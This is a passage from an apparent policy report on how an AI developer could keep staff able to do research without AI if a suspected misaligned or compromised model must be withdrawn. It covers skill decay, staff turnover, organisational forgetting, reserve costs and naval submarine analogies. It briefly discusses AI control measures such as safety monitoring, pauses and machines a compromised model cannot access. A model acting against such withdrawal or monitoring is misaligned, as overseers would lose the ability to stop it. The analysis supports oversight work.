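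The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The confidence interval for the change in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, compared with before AI, ran from a 24% drop to a 12% rise. A 24% drop in the odds would have brought their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also averaged results over the whole final phase, so it could have missed a short dip just after the AI was removed. And the experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have depended on it.

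*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

Both colonoscopy studies probably understate what AI researchers could lose through disuse. The doctors still handled the camera, looked at every image and removed polyps themselves, while an engineer who hands a failed training run to an AI may do none of the steps. The studies are more useful as a warning about the first days of a withdrawal, when even people who have stayed in practice may work less carefully than they used to because they have come to expect an AI to catch what they miss.

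### Whether lost skills would come back

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and interviewed 53 of them, about how Claude had changed their work. Some worried that their skills were fading. One said that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of documents and code that don't help solve it but do teach them how the whole system works, while people who use Claude go straight to the problem and learn much less. Another used to try every setting of a new tool but now asks AI, and no longer has the details in mind when talking to colleagues.

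Others were less concerned. One had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Another thought that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. One engineer admitted to losing software engineering skills but believed they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day return to how it was before AI, but withdrawing AI assistance would cause that return, even if only for a few weeks.

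These are opinions, and the survey was not anonymous, so staff may have been reluctant to tell their employer that they were losing their skills. The survey is also out of date as a measure of how much they depend on AI. At the time, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Nine months later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code.

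#### What research on relearning suggests

Research gives some support to the engineer who expected lost skills to return. People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, even when they seem to have forgotten it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus demonstrated this on himself in the nineteenth century by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and relearning them later. After a day, relearning took about a third less time than the original learning, and after a month it still took about a fifth less. An engineer who practised a meaningful skill for years would probably save a larger share of the time.

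Relearning can still take too long. Suppose an engineer needed two years to become good at tracing failures in large training runs and could relearn the skill in a fifth of that time. Relearning would take almost five months, longer than any withdrawal in the 2026 record. At the same rate, a skill that originally took two weeks to learn would take two working days to relearn.

A short refresher may also not be enough. Tatel cites a military study in which soldiers lost skills such as operating a tank's missile launcher, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore them. In another study he describes, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. Those students had learned the skills briefly and probably seldom used them, so they are a poor guide to senior engineers but may be a better one to staff who took one course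 on working without AI and never practised again.

People also need a working system, quick feedback and someone to ask. If AI is withdrawn, they may have a broken cluster and a queue of urgent faults, and the colleague who knows the answer will be busy. Many would by then be used to asking an AI. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude.

People can relearn only what they once knew. An engineer can recover the habit of isolating a fault by changing one setting at a time, but can't relearn how a scheduler works if AI agents wrote it and the engineer never learned it. The claim that skills would come back is therefore fairly convincing for general engineering, but much weaker for a company's own systems.

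A developer can find out which of its staff are only out of practice by giving them several similar tasks in a row and timing each one. Suppose an engineer once needed 10 hours for such a task. If the engineer now takes 20 hours, then 14, then 11, the skill is coming back quickly. If the times are 20, 19 and 19, a few days of practice won't be enough. *Procedural skill retention and decay* advises researchers to separate what people remember from what they relearn during testing. The first attempt shows how fast a developer can expect its staff to work on the first day of a withdrawal, and the later ones show how fast they might work by the second week.

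### When experienced people leave

Even if nobody forgets how to work without AI, some of the people who know how will leave. If 15% of them leave each year, 85% remain after one year, 72% after two and 61% after three. Total headcount won't reflect this loss if the developer replaces everyone who leaves. For each task, managers should therefore count only the people who have done it without AI.

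New staff may not fill the gap, because people who work with AI from the start can learn less. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which Anthropic's researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill an investigation would most need.

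The trial tested people soon after a single task, so it can't show how engineers develop over several years. But it supports a worry some senior staff raised in Anthropic's survey. One said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and that a more junior engineer would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Another was sad that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions, though those colleagues got better answers from Claude and learned faster. New staff may therefore learn faster but pick up less tacit knowledge.

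Losing staff who have worked without AI is harder to reverse than skill decay. Someone who is out of practice can relearn, but a new engineer who has never worked without AI must learn for the first time, and each year fewer people are left to teach them. Former staff could help for a while if the company stays in touch with them, although the systems would have changed since they left.

### When the systems change

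Agents can change a codebase faster than people can read it. The share of code that somebody understands depends on how much old code survives and how much of the new code people learn. Suppose a team starts the year understanding all its code. During the year, agents replace half of it, and the team learns a fifth of the replacement. The team then understands 60% of the code, made up of the 50% that survived and a fifth of the 50% that is new.

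If the same thing happens every year, the share falls to 40% after two years and 30% after three, and gradually approaches 20%. In the long run, the share that people understand depends only on what share of the new code they learn. If agents worked more slowly, the team would still approach 20%, only more slowly. A developer that wants people to understand half of its code in the long run has to make sure they learn half of what agents write.

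This calculation treats all code as equally important, but after a withdrawal a team would need to know how its training jobs start and could manage without knowing how its internal dashboards work. It also assumes that people either understand code or don't. An experienced engineer can work out unfamiliar code if it is clear and well organised, so the share is a guess about what people could do within the time a withdrawal allows.

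Researchers can lose ability because their field changes while they are out of practice. No study in medicine or psychology covers this loss well, because the tasks studied stay much the same. The human bowel, for example, doesn't change from one year to the next for the doctors who examine it. Studies of manufacturers come closer, since manufacturers change their designs and equipment while people are still learning to use them.

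### How whole organisations forget

Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's working knowledge through disuse, staff turnover and changes in its systems. It can happen so gradually that nobody notices until they need the knowledge. Scientific American reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they could no longer do several routine tasks. The case shows that a working group can lose everyday skills, but not how fast.

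Economists have estimated rates in manufacturing, where output and working hours leave good records. They use a simple model in which this month's knowledge is a fraction of last month's plus whatever new work adds:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, and q(t) is what people learn from that month's work. λ is the share of last month's knowledge that the organisation keeps. If λ is 1, it loses none. If λ is 0.9 and people learn nothing new, it loses a tenth of its remaining knowledge every month.

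Researchers cannot observe K directly, so they treat each ship or aircraft that a factory builds as a unit of experience and find the value of λ that best explains how many hours of work the next one takes. If recent production predicts those hours much better than older production does, the estimated λ is low.

#### Estimates from shipyards and an aircraft factory

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) applied this model to American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. It estimated λ at about 0.75 a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have only 3% of its knowledge left after a year (0.75¹²).

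Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used fuller archival records from the same shipyards and found that they had lost only a few percent of their knowledge a month. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated a λ of about 0.96 for Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner, which would leave 61% of the knowledge after a year.

| Monthly λ | Left after 3 months | Left after 12 months | Time to lose half |
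|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 88% | 61% | 17 months |
| 0.75 | 42% | 3% | 2.4 months |

The wartime yards rarely stopped work, so the records contain few long gaps in which to observe forgetting. The model instead counts any fall in productivity that researchers can't otherwise explain as forgetting, which is partly why the two shipyard estimates differ so much. If a yard changed what it built, for example, its older experience would seem to have lost value even if its workers remembered everything. With better records, researchers can explain more of the changes in productivity and attribute less to forgetting.

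Benkard studied a clearer case of interrupted work. Lockheed cut production of the TriStar sharply in the 1970s, and each aircraft later took more hours of labor to build. A model without forgetting can't easily explain that rise, because a factory's total past production never falls. Lockheed also introduced a new version of the aircraft, and Benkard allowed for the possibility that experience with one version might be only partly useful for the next.

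The TriStar figure is a better starting point than the original shipyard one, because it comes from a real interruption and Thompson's re-estimate of the shipyards is much closer to it. A developer could still forget faster than Lockheed did, because airliner designs change slowly, while agents may rewrite a training system within months. A λ of 0.75 is worth keeping as a pessimistic case for a team whose code changes quickly.

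#### What a λ of 0.75 would mean for output

An organisation with 3% of its knowledge left can still do more than 3% of its former work. In manufacturing, working time per unit often falls by about 20% each time accumulated experience doubles. If the same relationship holds in reverse, an organisation that retains 61% of its earlier knowledge takes about 17% longer per unit, and one that retains 3% takes roughly three times as long.

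Research may not follow that pattern, because a team that can't start a training run may get no results at all. The manufacturing relationship is therefore more useful for ordinary coding than for tasks that other work depends on.

In the model, practice offsets forgetting through q(t), which for unaided capacity should include only work from which people learn to manage without AI. If agents do everything, q(t) is close to zero and knowledge shrinks at a rate set by λ. If people keep doing a steady tenth of their former unaided work, their knowledge will eventually settle at about a tenth of its former level, whatever λ is, though a high λ delays the fall. By the manufacturing relationship, people with a tenth of the knowledge would take roughly twice as long per task, so even modest practice could preserve a useful ability.

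### Combining the losses

A planner can combine the three losses by multiplying what remains after each. Suppose, for illustration, that a year after agents took over a team's work, 85% of its experienced staff remain, and they have kept 80% of their skill and can work in 60% of the code. The team's unaided capacity would be 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 41% of what it was.

None of the losses in this example looks disastrous alone, but together they remove more than half of the capacity. Capacity would be 48% if every experienced person had stayed, 51% if the team had kept its full skill, and 68% if the team understood all the code. This suggests that a developer with these numbers should put more effort into helping people learn the code than into general coding practice.

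The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as two other sets of invented figures show.

| Remaining after one year | Mild case | Middle case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Skill per person | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Code they can work in | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Unaided capacity | 77% | 41% | 15% |

The middle case is equivalent to a λ of about 0.93 a month, which is faster forgetting than at Lockheed but much slower than in the first shipyard estimate. The assumptions therefore aren't extreme by the standards of manufacturing, though this comparison doesn't confirm them. A planner should use either λ or the three separate losses, but not both, because estimates of λ for a whole factory already include workers who forgot, workers who left and changes in the product. Multiplying them by the separate losses would count the same decline twice.

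Multiplication also assumes that the losses are unrelated. The true figure will be lower if the people who leave knew the most important code. It could be higher if a developer measures skill on unfamiliar code, because the slower times would already reflect some of the lost knowledge of the systems. To avoid counting that loss twice, staff should do the skill test on code they know, and managers should separately estimate how much of the code staff can work in.

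A developer can replace the assumed figures with its own measurements within a year. Staff records show how many experienced people remain, and repeating the same kinds of unaided tasks after six and twelve months shows how much skill they have kept. Managers could also pick 20 important code components at random, ask who could change each one safely without AI, and have some of those people demonstrate it. Small samples will give only rough estimates, but these will be more relevant than even precise figures from a shipyard because they come from the developer's own staff.

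The 41% applies to the first days of a withdrawal. If the withdrawal lasted for months, capacity would rise as people recovered some of their skill and learned some of the unfamiliar code. Suppose that after six weeks they had regained 95% of their skill and could work in 70% of the code. Capacity would then be about 57%, even if no one had returned to the company. But the most urgent work, such as securing the systems and saving the training runs in progress, comes in the first week, before most of that recovery.

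## Working out the size and cost of a reserve

A developer uses resources to maintain a reserve every year, even if it never has to withdraw a model. Most of the loss is research that doesn't get done, because people who practise without AI produce less than they would with their agents.

Count the output of one AI-assisted hour as 1. An unaided hour then produces 1/g. If staff spend a share t of their time working unaided, total output falls from 1 to (1 − t) + t/g, so the share of output lost is:

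t(1 − 1/g)

If t is 5%, or about one working day a month, the developer loses 1.7% of its output when g is 1.5, 3.75% when g is 4 and 4.6% when g is 12. The loss can't exceed 5%, however good the models become, because the most the developer can lose is everything it would have produced in those hours.

The true loss could be smaller. Computing power also limits research, so a company's progress may fall by less than its researchers' output. Before a day of unaided work, researchers could also queue experiments for their agents to run. But some agents need a person's approval before they continue, so several projects may have to wait while that person works unaided.

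### Pay, tools and computing

When existing staff do the practising, adding their pay to the lost output would count the same hours twice. A developer can still use pay to put a price on the lost output, since it could hire extra people to make up the work.

OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. TechSpot reports that the average covers about 4,000 employees and comes from data OpenAI shared with investors. The average excludes salaries, and researchers may well receive more than other employees.

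If a developer's 1,000 researchers each receive that amount every year and spend 5% of their time unaided, the developer needs about 39 more researchers to restore its output when g is 4, at a cost of roughly $58 million a year in stock. When g is 12, it needs 48 more, at $72 million. These estimates are probably low, because they exclude salaries and recruitment, and a company normally expects its researchers' work to be worth more than their pay.

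A reserve also needs tools that work without AI and some computers that a compromised model can't access. The cost of the computers depends mostly on how long they stand idle. Keeping 1% of a developer's research computing idle could cost more than the staff time for a small reserve. The developer can avoid most of that cost by using the separate machines for ordinary research that doesn't need a connection to the main systems.

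### When a reserve pays for itself in output

A reserve recovers some of its cost if staff get more done during a withdrawal than they would have without practice. Four more quantities are needed to work out how long that takes:

- p is the probability, each year, of a withdrawal that removes all AI.
- D is the number of days the withdrawal lasts.
- u1 is the share of their full unaided capacity that staff have if the developer keeps a reserve.
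- u0 is the share they have if it doesn't.

Since staff with their full unaided capacity produce 1/g of normal output, the reserve adds D(u1 − u0)/g days' worth during a withdrawal. Practice costs 365·t(1 − 1/g) days' worth every year. The reserve breaks even when p times the gain equals the yearly cost, which happens when:

D = 365·t(g − 1) / (p(u1 − u0))

If t is 5%, p is 10%, u1 is 0.9 and u0 is 0.5, the withdrawal would have to last about 228 days when g is 1.5, about 1,370 days (three years and nine months) when g is 4, and almost 14 years when g is 12. On the evidence of 2026, the longest withdrawal that seems worth planning for is about three months.

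All of these inputs are assumptions. The 10% may be too high, since no 2026 event is known to have left a developer's researchers without any AI for a full working day. u0 is close to the middle case in the earlier estimate of how fast the ability decays. u1 is generous. If the manufacturing relationship in that estimate held for research, people who did only a twentieth of their former unaided work would eventually take about 2.6 times as long over each task, which would put u1 nearer 0.4. But the formula depends only on the gap between u1 and u0, which could still be 0.4 if people who never practised lost almost all their unaided ability.

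The table shows how many days a withdrawal must last to break even when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | g = 1.5 | g = 4 | g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 228 | 1,370 | 5,020 |
| Staff spend 2% of their time unaided | 91 | 548 | 2,010 |
| A 50% chance of withdrawal each year | 46 | 274 | 1,000 |
| The reserve preserves 0.2 of capacity, not 0.4 | 456 | 2,740 | 10,040 |
| 2% of time, a 30% yearly chance, 0.6 preserved | 20 | 122 | 446 |

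The last row assumes, in the reserve's favour, that a little practice preserves a lot of ability and that all AI is withdrawn about once every three years. Even then, if g is 4, the withdrawal would have to last four months to justify the reserve. Unaided work adds still less if an older model stays available, as one did in most of the 2026 withdrawals.

The more AI speeds up research, the weaker the argument from output becomes, because practising without AI gives up more output and recovers less during a withdrawal. A developer could justify a reserve by output alone only if AI sped up its staff's work modestly and the developer expected long or frequent withdrawals. Otherwise, it would have to justify the reserve on safety grounds. People must be able to do the work that suspect models must not be allowed to do, and having those people ready may make managers more willing to switch a model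 off.

### How many people the safety work needs

A developer should work out the size of its reserve from the urgent work and the time available to do it. The break-even formula can't be used to set the size. A reserve with twice as many members, each practising for the same share of their time, costs twice as much and preserves roughly twice as much ability, so the break-even time stays the same.

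Suppose the urgent jobs would take 480 person-days for people who have lost none of their ability to work without AI, and managers want the jobs done in 15 working days. That would take 32 people, or 40 if they have kept 80% of their speed. If a fifth of the reserve might be on leave or have left the company, the developer needs 50. The 480 is invented, but the developer can estimate its own figure by timing staff on sample tasks done without AI. Adding people won't always make the work faster, because some steps of an investigation can't start until others finish.

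If 50 people in an organisation of 1,000 researchers each spend a tenth of their time working unaided, they use 0.5% of total staff time. If g is 4, the developer loses about 0.4% of its output, which it can make up by hiring about four more people at a cost of roughly $6 million a year in stock. No one knows whether working unaided for a tenth of their time would keep the 50 at 80% of full speed, so the developer would have to test them.

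A team like this can also make up for the output lost to maintaining it by ending the withdrawal sooner. That loss is at most 1.8 days' worth of normal output a year, so if p is 10%, the team has to shorten each withdrawal by about 18 days to break even. This holds whatever the value of g, because each day saved restores almost a full day of AI-assisted work. With a fallback model that preserves a third of normal output, the team would have to save about 25 days.

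Nobody knows whether trained investigators would save that much time. Reviews can take months, as OpenAI's did after July, but investigators can't shorten a withdrawal by working faster if managers have already restored AI assistance.

### Whether managers would switch a model off more readily

There appears to be no direct evidence that a reserve makes managers more willing to withdraw a model. No published account of OpenAI's 2026 withdrawals credits a human reserve. The August restrictions on Astra are consistent with managers stopping a model more readily when work can continue, but that work continued with other models rather than unaided people.

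A reserve would do little to reassure managers who worry mainly about lost output. If g is 12, an organisation with 90% of its unaided capacity produces 7.5% of its normal output during a complete withdrawal. With 50%, it produces about 4%. A manager who won't accept losing 96% of output probably wouldn't accept losing 92.5% either.

Managers may also hesitate to withdraw a model because they fear that nobody could save a failing training run without it, or that nobody could find the model's fault and it might have to stay off indefinitely. A team that has already shown it can do both jobs gives them a reason to act, even if it would produce very little research.

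A developer can work out how large this benefit would have to be. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model will cause serious harm unless managers withdraw it on suspicion alone, and that a reserve makes them 10 percentage points more likely to withdraw it. The reserve then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the harm in any year. If it costs $6 million a year, it is worth keeping if the harm would cost more than $6 billion. If the reserve makes managers only one percentage point more likely to act, that threshold rises to $60 billion.

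Developers' safety policies are meant to prevent disasters on that scale, so the small team could be worth funding. But its value depends heavily on the 10 points, which are a guess. The effect could even be negative if managers who believe they can always switch a model off give it more access than they otherwise would.

### Keeping a team or rebuilding it later

A developer could plan to rebuild its human research capability if needed instead of keeping a reserve. Navies have faced a similar choice, because years can pass between designing one class of nuclear submarine and the next.

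In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), the research organisation RAND compared two ways for American shipyards to get through a gap in design work. A shipyard could let its design staff shrink to match the remaining work and hire again later, or it could keep more people than that work required. RAND simulated each shipyard's workforce as people joined, gained experience, retired or left. A workforce with many new people took longer to finish a design, and RAND added 1% to the design's cost for every 1% of delay.

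In the main scenario, the next design would start in 2014, last 15 years and take about 35 million hours of work. RAND estimated the results separately for the two shipyards that could do the design work.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gap and new design, with the core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
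| New design, without the core | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from keeping the core | 10% | 36% |
| Delay without the core | About 3 years | About 7 years |

Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) explain in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of this research, that the 800 and 1,050 include people the shipyards needed anyway for remaining work. Electric Boat expected to have work for at least 400, so it would have had to find other work for up to 400 more. Newport News would save more by keeping a core because its aircraft carrier design work was due to end around 2015, leaving it fewer people to rebuild from.

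A shipyard could also keep too many people. At Electric Boat, keeping a core of more than about 1,400 would have cost more than letting the staff shrink and rebuilding later. The saving also depended heavily on the length of the gap. A core would have saved between nothing and 14% if the new design started in 2009, depending on how much work the design took, and 28% to 31% if it started in 2018.

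RAND advises using these results to compare strategies, not to set budgets. The shipyards supplied much of the data and stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep more people, although RAND checked the data against figures from other shipyards.

The shipyards also believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their skill at designing new ones. Support work resembles supervising agents, because in both, people examine and correct work they didn't create. RAND did not measure this loss of skill, but the shipyards' belief gives a developer another reason to test supervisors before counting them as part of its reserve.

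The cheapest plan needed almost no separate reserve. The Navy would start the new design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, so designers would stay in practice by doing real work. This would cost 17% less at Electric Boat than the best plan with a 15-year design, and 22% less at Newport News. Schank and colleagues warn that substitutes, such as designing submarines that may never be built, might not preserve skills as well. An AI developer could similarly give its reserve useful research to do without AI, so that the practice hours produce at least 1/g of their normal output.

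#### The gap before Britain's Astute submarines

In an earlier study, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), RAND recommended a much smaller core for Britain of about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen. This would cost perhaps £15 million a year, or £75,000 per person. RAND counted how many people each specialty needed to preserve its knowledge, from a few in some to about two dozen in marine engineering.

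The American cores are larger partly because RAND sought the workforce that would make the next design cheapest, rather than the smallest one that would preserve the knowledge. An AI developer has to make the same distinction, because it may need only a few people with each skill to investigate a model but many more to continue its research at a useful speed.

Britain had already gone almost 20 years between designing its Vanguard submarines and working on the next class, Astute. Employment at the shipyard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000 as orders ended, and many designers and engineers retired or changed careers.

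*Learning from Experience* (RAND, 2011) cites a 2009 report by the National Audit Office, which examines British government spending. By then, the Astute submarine contract was expected to cost £1.35 billion (53%) more than the original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. The National Audit Office (2011) later reported that the cost of the whole programme had risen by £1 billion in three years.

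The gap caused only part of this. The Ministry of Defence had handed the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, at a price that proved unrealistically low. It also expected new design software to save labour, but the software increased costs. Builders then started before the design was finished and had to redo some of their work. In its 2005 study, RAND considered it hard to separate the gap's effect from these other problems.

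At £15 million a year, a 200-person core would have cost £300 million over 20 years, or 22% of the £1.35 billion overrun. Keeping one would have been cheaper if, by preventing the gap, it had avoided more than about a fifth of the overrun. This rough calculation ignores inflation and the value of receiving the submarines earlier.

Rebuilding the lost skill took outside experts as well as money. In 2003, the ministry brought in about 100 experienced designers and managers from Electric Boat, which had kept designing submarines. They set up the design tools, produced detailed drawings and taught the shipyard newer building methods. One Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director. Even so, Scott's *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* describes a loss of knowledge and skills that continued to affect British submarine programmes in the 25 years before 2026.

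Astute also provides some indirect evidence on whether in-house skill makes managers readier to intervene. The ministry had cut its staff at the shipyard from 50 during the Vanguard programme to four, and the extent of the problems emerged only in 2002, when the programme was about three years late. With more experts there, the ministry would probably have noticed sooner, but it might not have been able to do much because the contract had given the company authority over the design.

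Avoiding a gap also has drawbacks. The ministry later slowed construction of the Astute submarines so that the shipyard would not run out of work before the next project. According to DefenceTalk, the National Audit Office found that the delays would add £200 million to the programme's cost and leave the navy short of submarines for part of the following decade.

#### Where the comparison fails

The American shipyards expected to design another submarine, while a developer may never face a complete withdrawal, which makes a reserve less likely to pay for itself. In RAND's table, Electric Boat would spend $0.6 billion on the core to save $1 billion on the new design, so the core would pay for itself only if the chance of a new design was above 60%. Newport News would spend $0.9 billion to save $3 billion, so the chance would have to be above 30%.

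An AI developer also gives up more to keep people in practice. Submarine designers' time is less valuable when there is no submarine to design, but researchers could spend every practice hour working with agents instead. The savings RAND estimated therefore can't be applied to an AI developer.

However, a developer has far less time to rebuild. A shipyard can spend years hiring and training new designers before they are fully productive, while a withdrawal of AI assistance may last only weeks.

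Outside help would also be harder to find than it was for the Astute submarine programme, which Electric Boat could rescue because its own staff had stayed in practice. Other AI developers' researchers will probably be just as used to working with agents, and they won't know the code. RAND saw a similar problem in 2005. It advised that Britain and the United States could keep each other's designers busy only if their submarine programmes were at different stages, but the programmes weren't staggered in that way.

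The submarine studies therefore support keeping a small team for urgent safety work more than keeping a large reserve to continue research. The developer can't rebuild the small team in time once AI assistance is withdrawn, and the team is cheap enough to keep even if that never happens.

### Competition between developers

A developer that keeps a reserve will fall slightly behind an otherwise identical competitor that doesn't. If its staff spend 5% of their time unaided, it loses about 14 days' worth of normal output a year when g is 4, and at most about 18 however large g is. This is similar to the length of OpenAI's pauses in 2026, but it recurs every year. With the 50-person team, the developer loses less than two days' worth a year. Either loss could grow over time if this year's research makes next year's faster.

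Competition is therefore a serious argument against a reserve that includes everyone, but a weak argument against a small team. Developers have accepted larger delays on their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, while Anthropic, citing a risk report, said it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing for stock market listings at the time. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted.

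OpenAI had just dealt with a serious break-in, which made its pause easier to justify. A reserve also costs money in years without such an incident, when managers looking for savings may see little reason to keep it.

OpenAI's monitoring gives a sense of what a developer will spend on safety while it competes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It covers all use of Astra, and all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. OpenAI has said that it won't charge customers for the monitoring.

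OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors in this way. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would add about 5% to the total, and if it were a tenth, about 2%. Computing power and staff time aren't interchangeable, so these figures only show that monitoring and a reserve may have similar costs. Monitoring is useful every day and can catch the behaviour that leads to a withdrawal, so a developer that could afford only one should probably choose monitoring. Few developers would have to choose, though, because the small team costs so little.

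#### Whether a shared requirement would help

If a regulator or an industry agreement required every developer to keep a reserve, those that complied would not fall behind each other by keeping one. Each would still lose as much output as if it kept a reserve voluntarily, so the break-even time would not change. A requirement would help most where a developer thinks a reserve is worthwhile but won't keep one unless its competitors do.

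The wording of a rule would affect how heavily it burdens different developers. Requiring a share of staff time would burden them fairly evenly, because the share of output lost varies little once g is 4 or more. A fixed number of people would be much harder on small developers, because a team of 50 is 5% of an organisation of 1,000 researchers but half of an organisation of 100.

Regulators would also struggle to check compliance. A company could easily record that its staff worked without AI for a day each month, even if they spent that day on tasks that never needed it. To find out whether the reserve could do research without AI, inspectors would have to watch its members trace a fault or examine a model unaided, on the company's own systems. Developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction would not have to pay for a reserve at all.

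The leading developers have shown some interest in acting together. The Next Web reports that they signed a joint letter urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. But signing the letter doesn't commit a company to maintain the research skills of any of its own staff.

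## Choosing who forms the reserve and what they need

A developer can afford a small team for urgent safety work, but it still has to decide who belongs to the team and how they stay in practice. It could employ a standing team that never uses AI, rotate staff through periods of working without AI, ask everyone to work without it for a small share of their time, or arrange for outsiders to take over the work if AI is withdrawn. No published study appears to compare these arrangements at an AI developer, so planners have to reason from what happens to unused skills and from how other organisations keep knowledge they rarely need.

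### A standing team

People on a standing team stay the most skilled because they launch runs, trace faults and examine models without AI every week. They can start work within an hour of a withdrawal, and they know which of the company's tools stop working when the models are off.

A team that works without agents moves more slowly than everyone else. If agents make people four times as productive (g = 4), five people working unaided produce about as much as one and a quarter people with agents, so they can't follow every change to the main codebase. A team left to its own projects would gradually become expert in a system the company no longer uses. The developer can slow this by giving the team work on current code that is useful even if AI assistance is never withdrawn, such as reading agents' changes to the permissions system by hand or reproducing a recent result.

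Recruitment may be the hardest part, judging by how many developers in METR's follow-up trial avoided working without AI. Some people would probably enjoy the job, but anyone who gives up agents for several years will finish fewer projects than their colleagues, and later employers may doubt that they can direct agents well. Terms of about a year would limit the harm to their careers, as would promotion rules that reward finding faults rather than completing experiments.

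### Rotation through unaided periods

Under rotation, a larger group takes turns working without AI. Fifty people who each spend a tenth of their time this way use as many hours as a standing team of five. Because they spend the rest of their time on the company's current systems, they know the code much better than a standing team would, though each of them is less fluent without AI. On any given day about five of them are already working unaided, and the others can join once they have handed over or stopped their agents' work.

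Spreading unaided work across the year looks safer than doing it all at once, since people can lose much of a new skill within months. Someone who works unaided for one week each quarter goes 12 weeks between periods, while someone who does four weeks once a year goes 48. However, a week may be too short to finish a difficult investigation, so a developer could make one of the four periods longer and give the group a harder problem then.

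Rotations usually fail because they are postponed. A manager with a deadline will ask to keep an engineer for one more month, and after a year of this, many members of the reserve may not have worked unaided since joining. Managers should count only members who completed their last period of unaided work.

Staff would probably accept rotating through the reserve more readily than a permanent post in it, much as engineers accept overnight on-call duty if it is shared fairly. Each person would give up only a few weeks of AI-assisted work a year, and managers can lower that person's targets to match. The duty would harm careers more if only junior staff had to do it. Rotation also lets people who learned the work before AI agents were available teach those who didn't, which is harder with a permanent team that works apart from everyone else.

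### A small share of everyone's time

A developer could instead have all its researchers work without AI for one day a month. This would maintain general habits, such as reading error messages closely, searching documentation and asking colleagues. If AI were withdrawn, everyone could do some work on the first day, though slowly.

Practising without AI one day a month may not preserve the ability to trace a hard fault. A crash that Claude diagnosed at Anthropic in two hours would usually have taken a person two to three days, so someone with one day a month would have to stop partway through. Three consecutive days each quarter would take the same total time and let people finish.

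The arrangement is fair, since nobody falls behind their immediate colleagues, but it is the easiest to turn into a formality because people will tend to save simple jobs for the unaided day or spend it in meetings. The arrangement also loses far more output than a team of 50, because it includes many people whose work the company could postpone during a withdrawal.

#### The Navy's return to the stars

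A much smaller reserve may be worth having if it covers one specific failure. The US Navy has done this with celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars. In 1998, the US Naval Academy announced that it was dropping its course in the subject, as satellite navigation was replacing it. It brought the subject back in the 2015–16 academic year, out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The new teaching took only a few hours, enough for students to learn the principles but not to become fluent navigators.

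The Navy keeps this inexpensive, limited reserve for one specific failure, the loss of satellite positioning. An officer only has to find the ship's approximate position, not run the whole ship by older methods. The officer also needs a sextant, an accurate clock and an almanac on board.

An AI developer could teach everyone responsible for a live training run how to save its progress and shut it down without an agent. Three hours of lessons a year would take about 0.17% of a researcher's time, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. But agents may change how a training run starts and stops within months, and someone would have to rewrite the lesson each time they did.

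### An outside reserve

Universities, government institutes and former staff could supply people whom the developer doesn't have to employ full time. Outsiders are under less pressure to bring back a profitable model, so they are useful for judging the evidence before the model returns. Academics could continue their usual careers, and former staff might welcome a retainer if it let them take another job, though this may be difficult to arrange because many would go to a competitor.

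Outsiders need contracts, security checks, accounts and time to learn the systems, which could delay them by weeks if nobody has prepared in advance. They may also rely on AI as heavily as the developer's own staff, possibly on the same models. For example, a university group that normally works through Claude would be a poor reserve if Claude were withdrawn.

Former staff start with an advantage, but it fades as the code changes. If agents replace half the codebase each year, someone who left two years ago will recognise only about a quarter of it. Former staff may therefore be more useful as teachers before a withdrawal than as emergency workers during one. Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, brought back a retired physicist to teach, according to an account carried by the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the laboratory. He had led the weapons-design group from 1978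 to 1981, and he lectured and wrote a textbook for a three-year course that admitted about a dozen future designers every two years.

### Matching the arrangements to the withdrawals

| Arrangement | Suspected misalignment | Compromise | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing team | Can begin the investigation at once | Can begin at once if it has its own clean machines | Adds little while an older model works |
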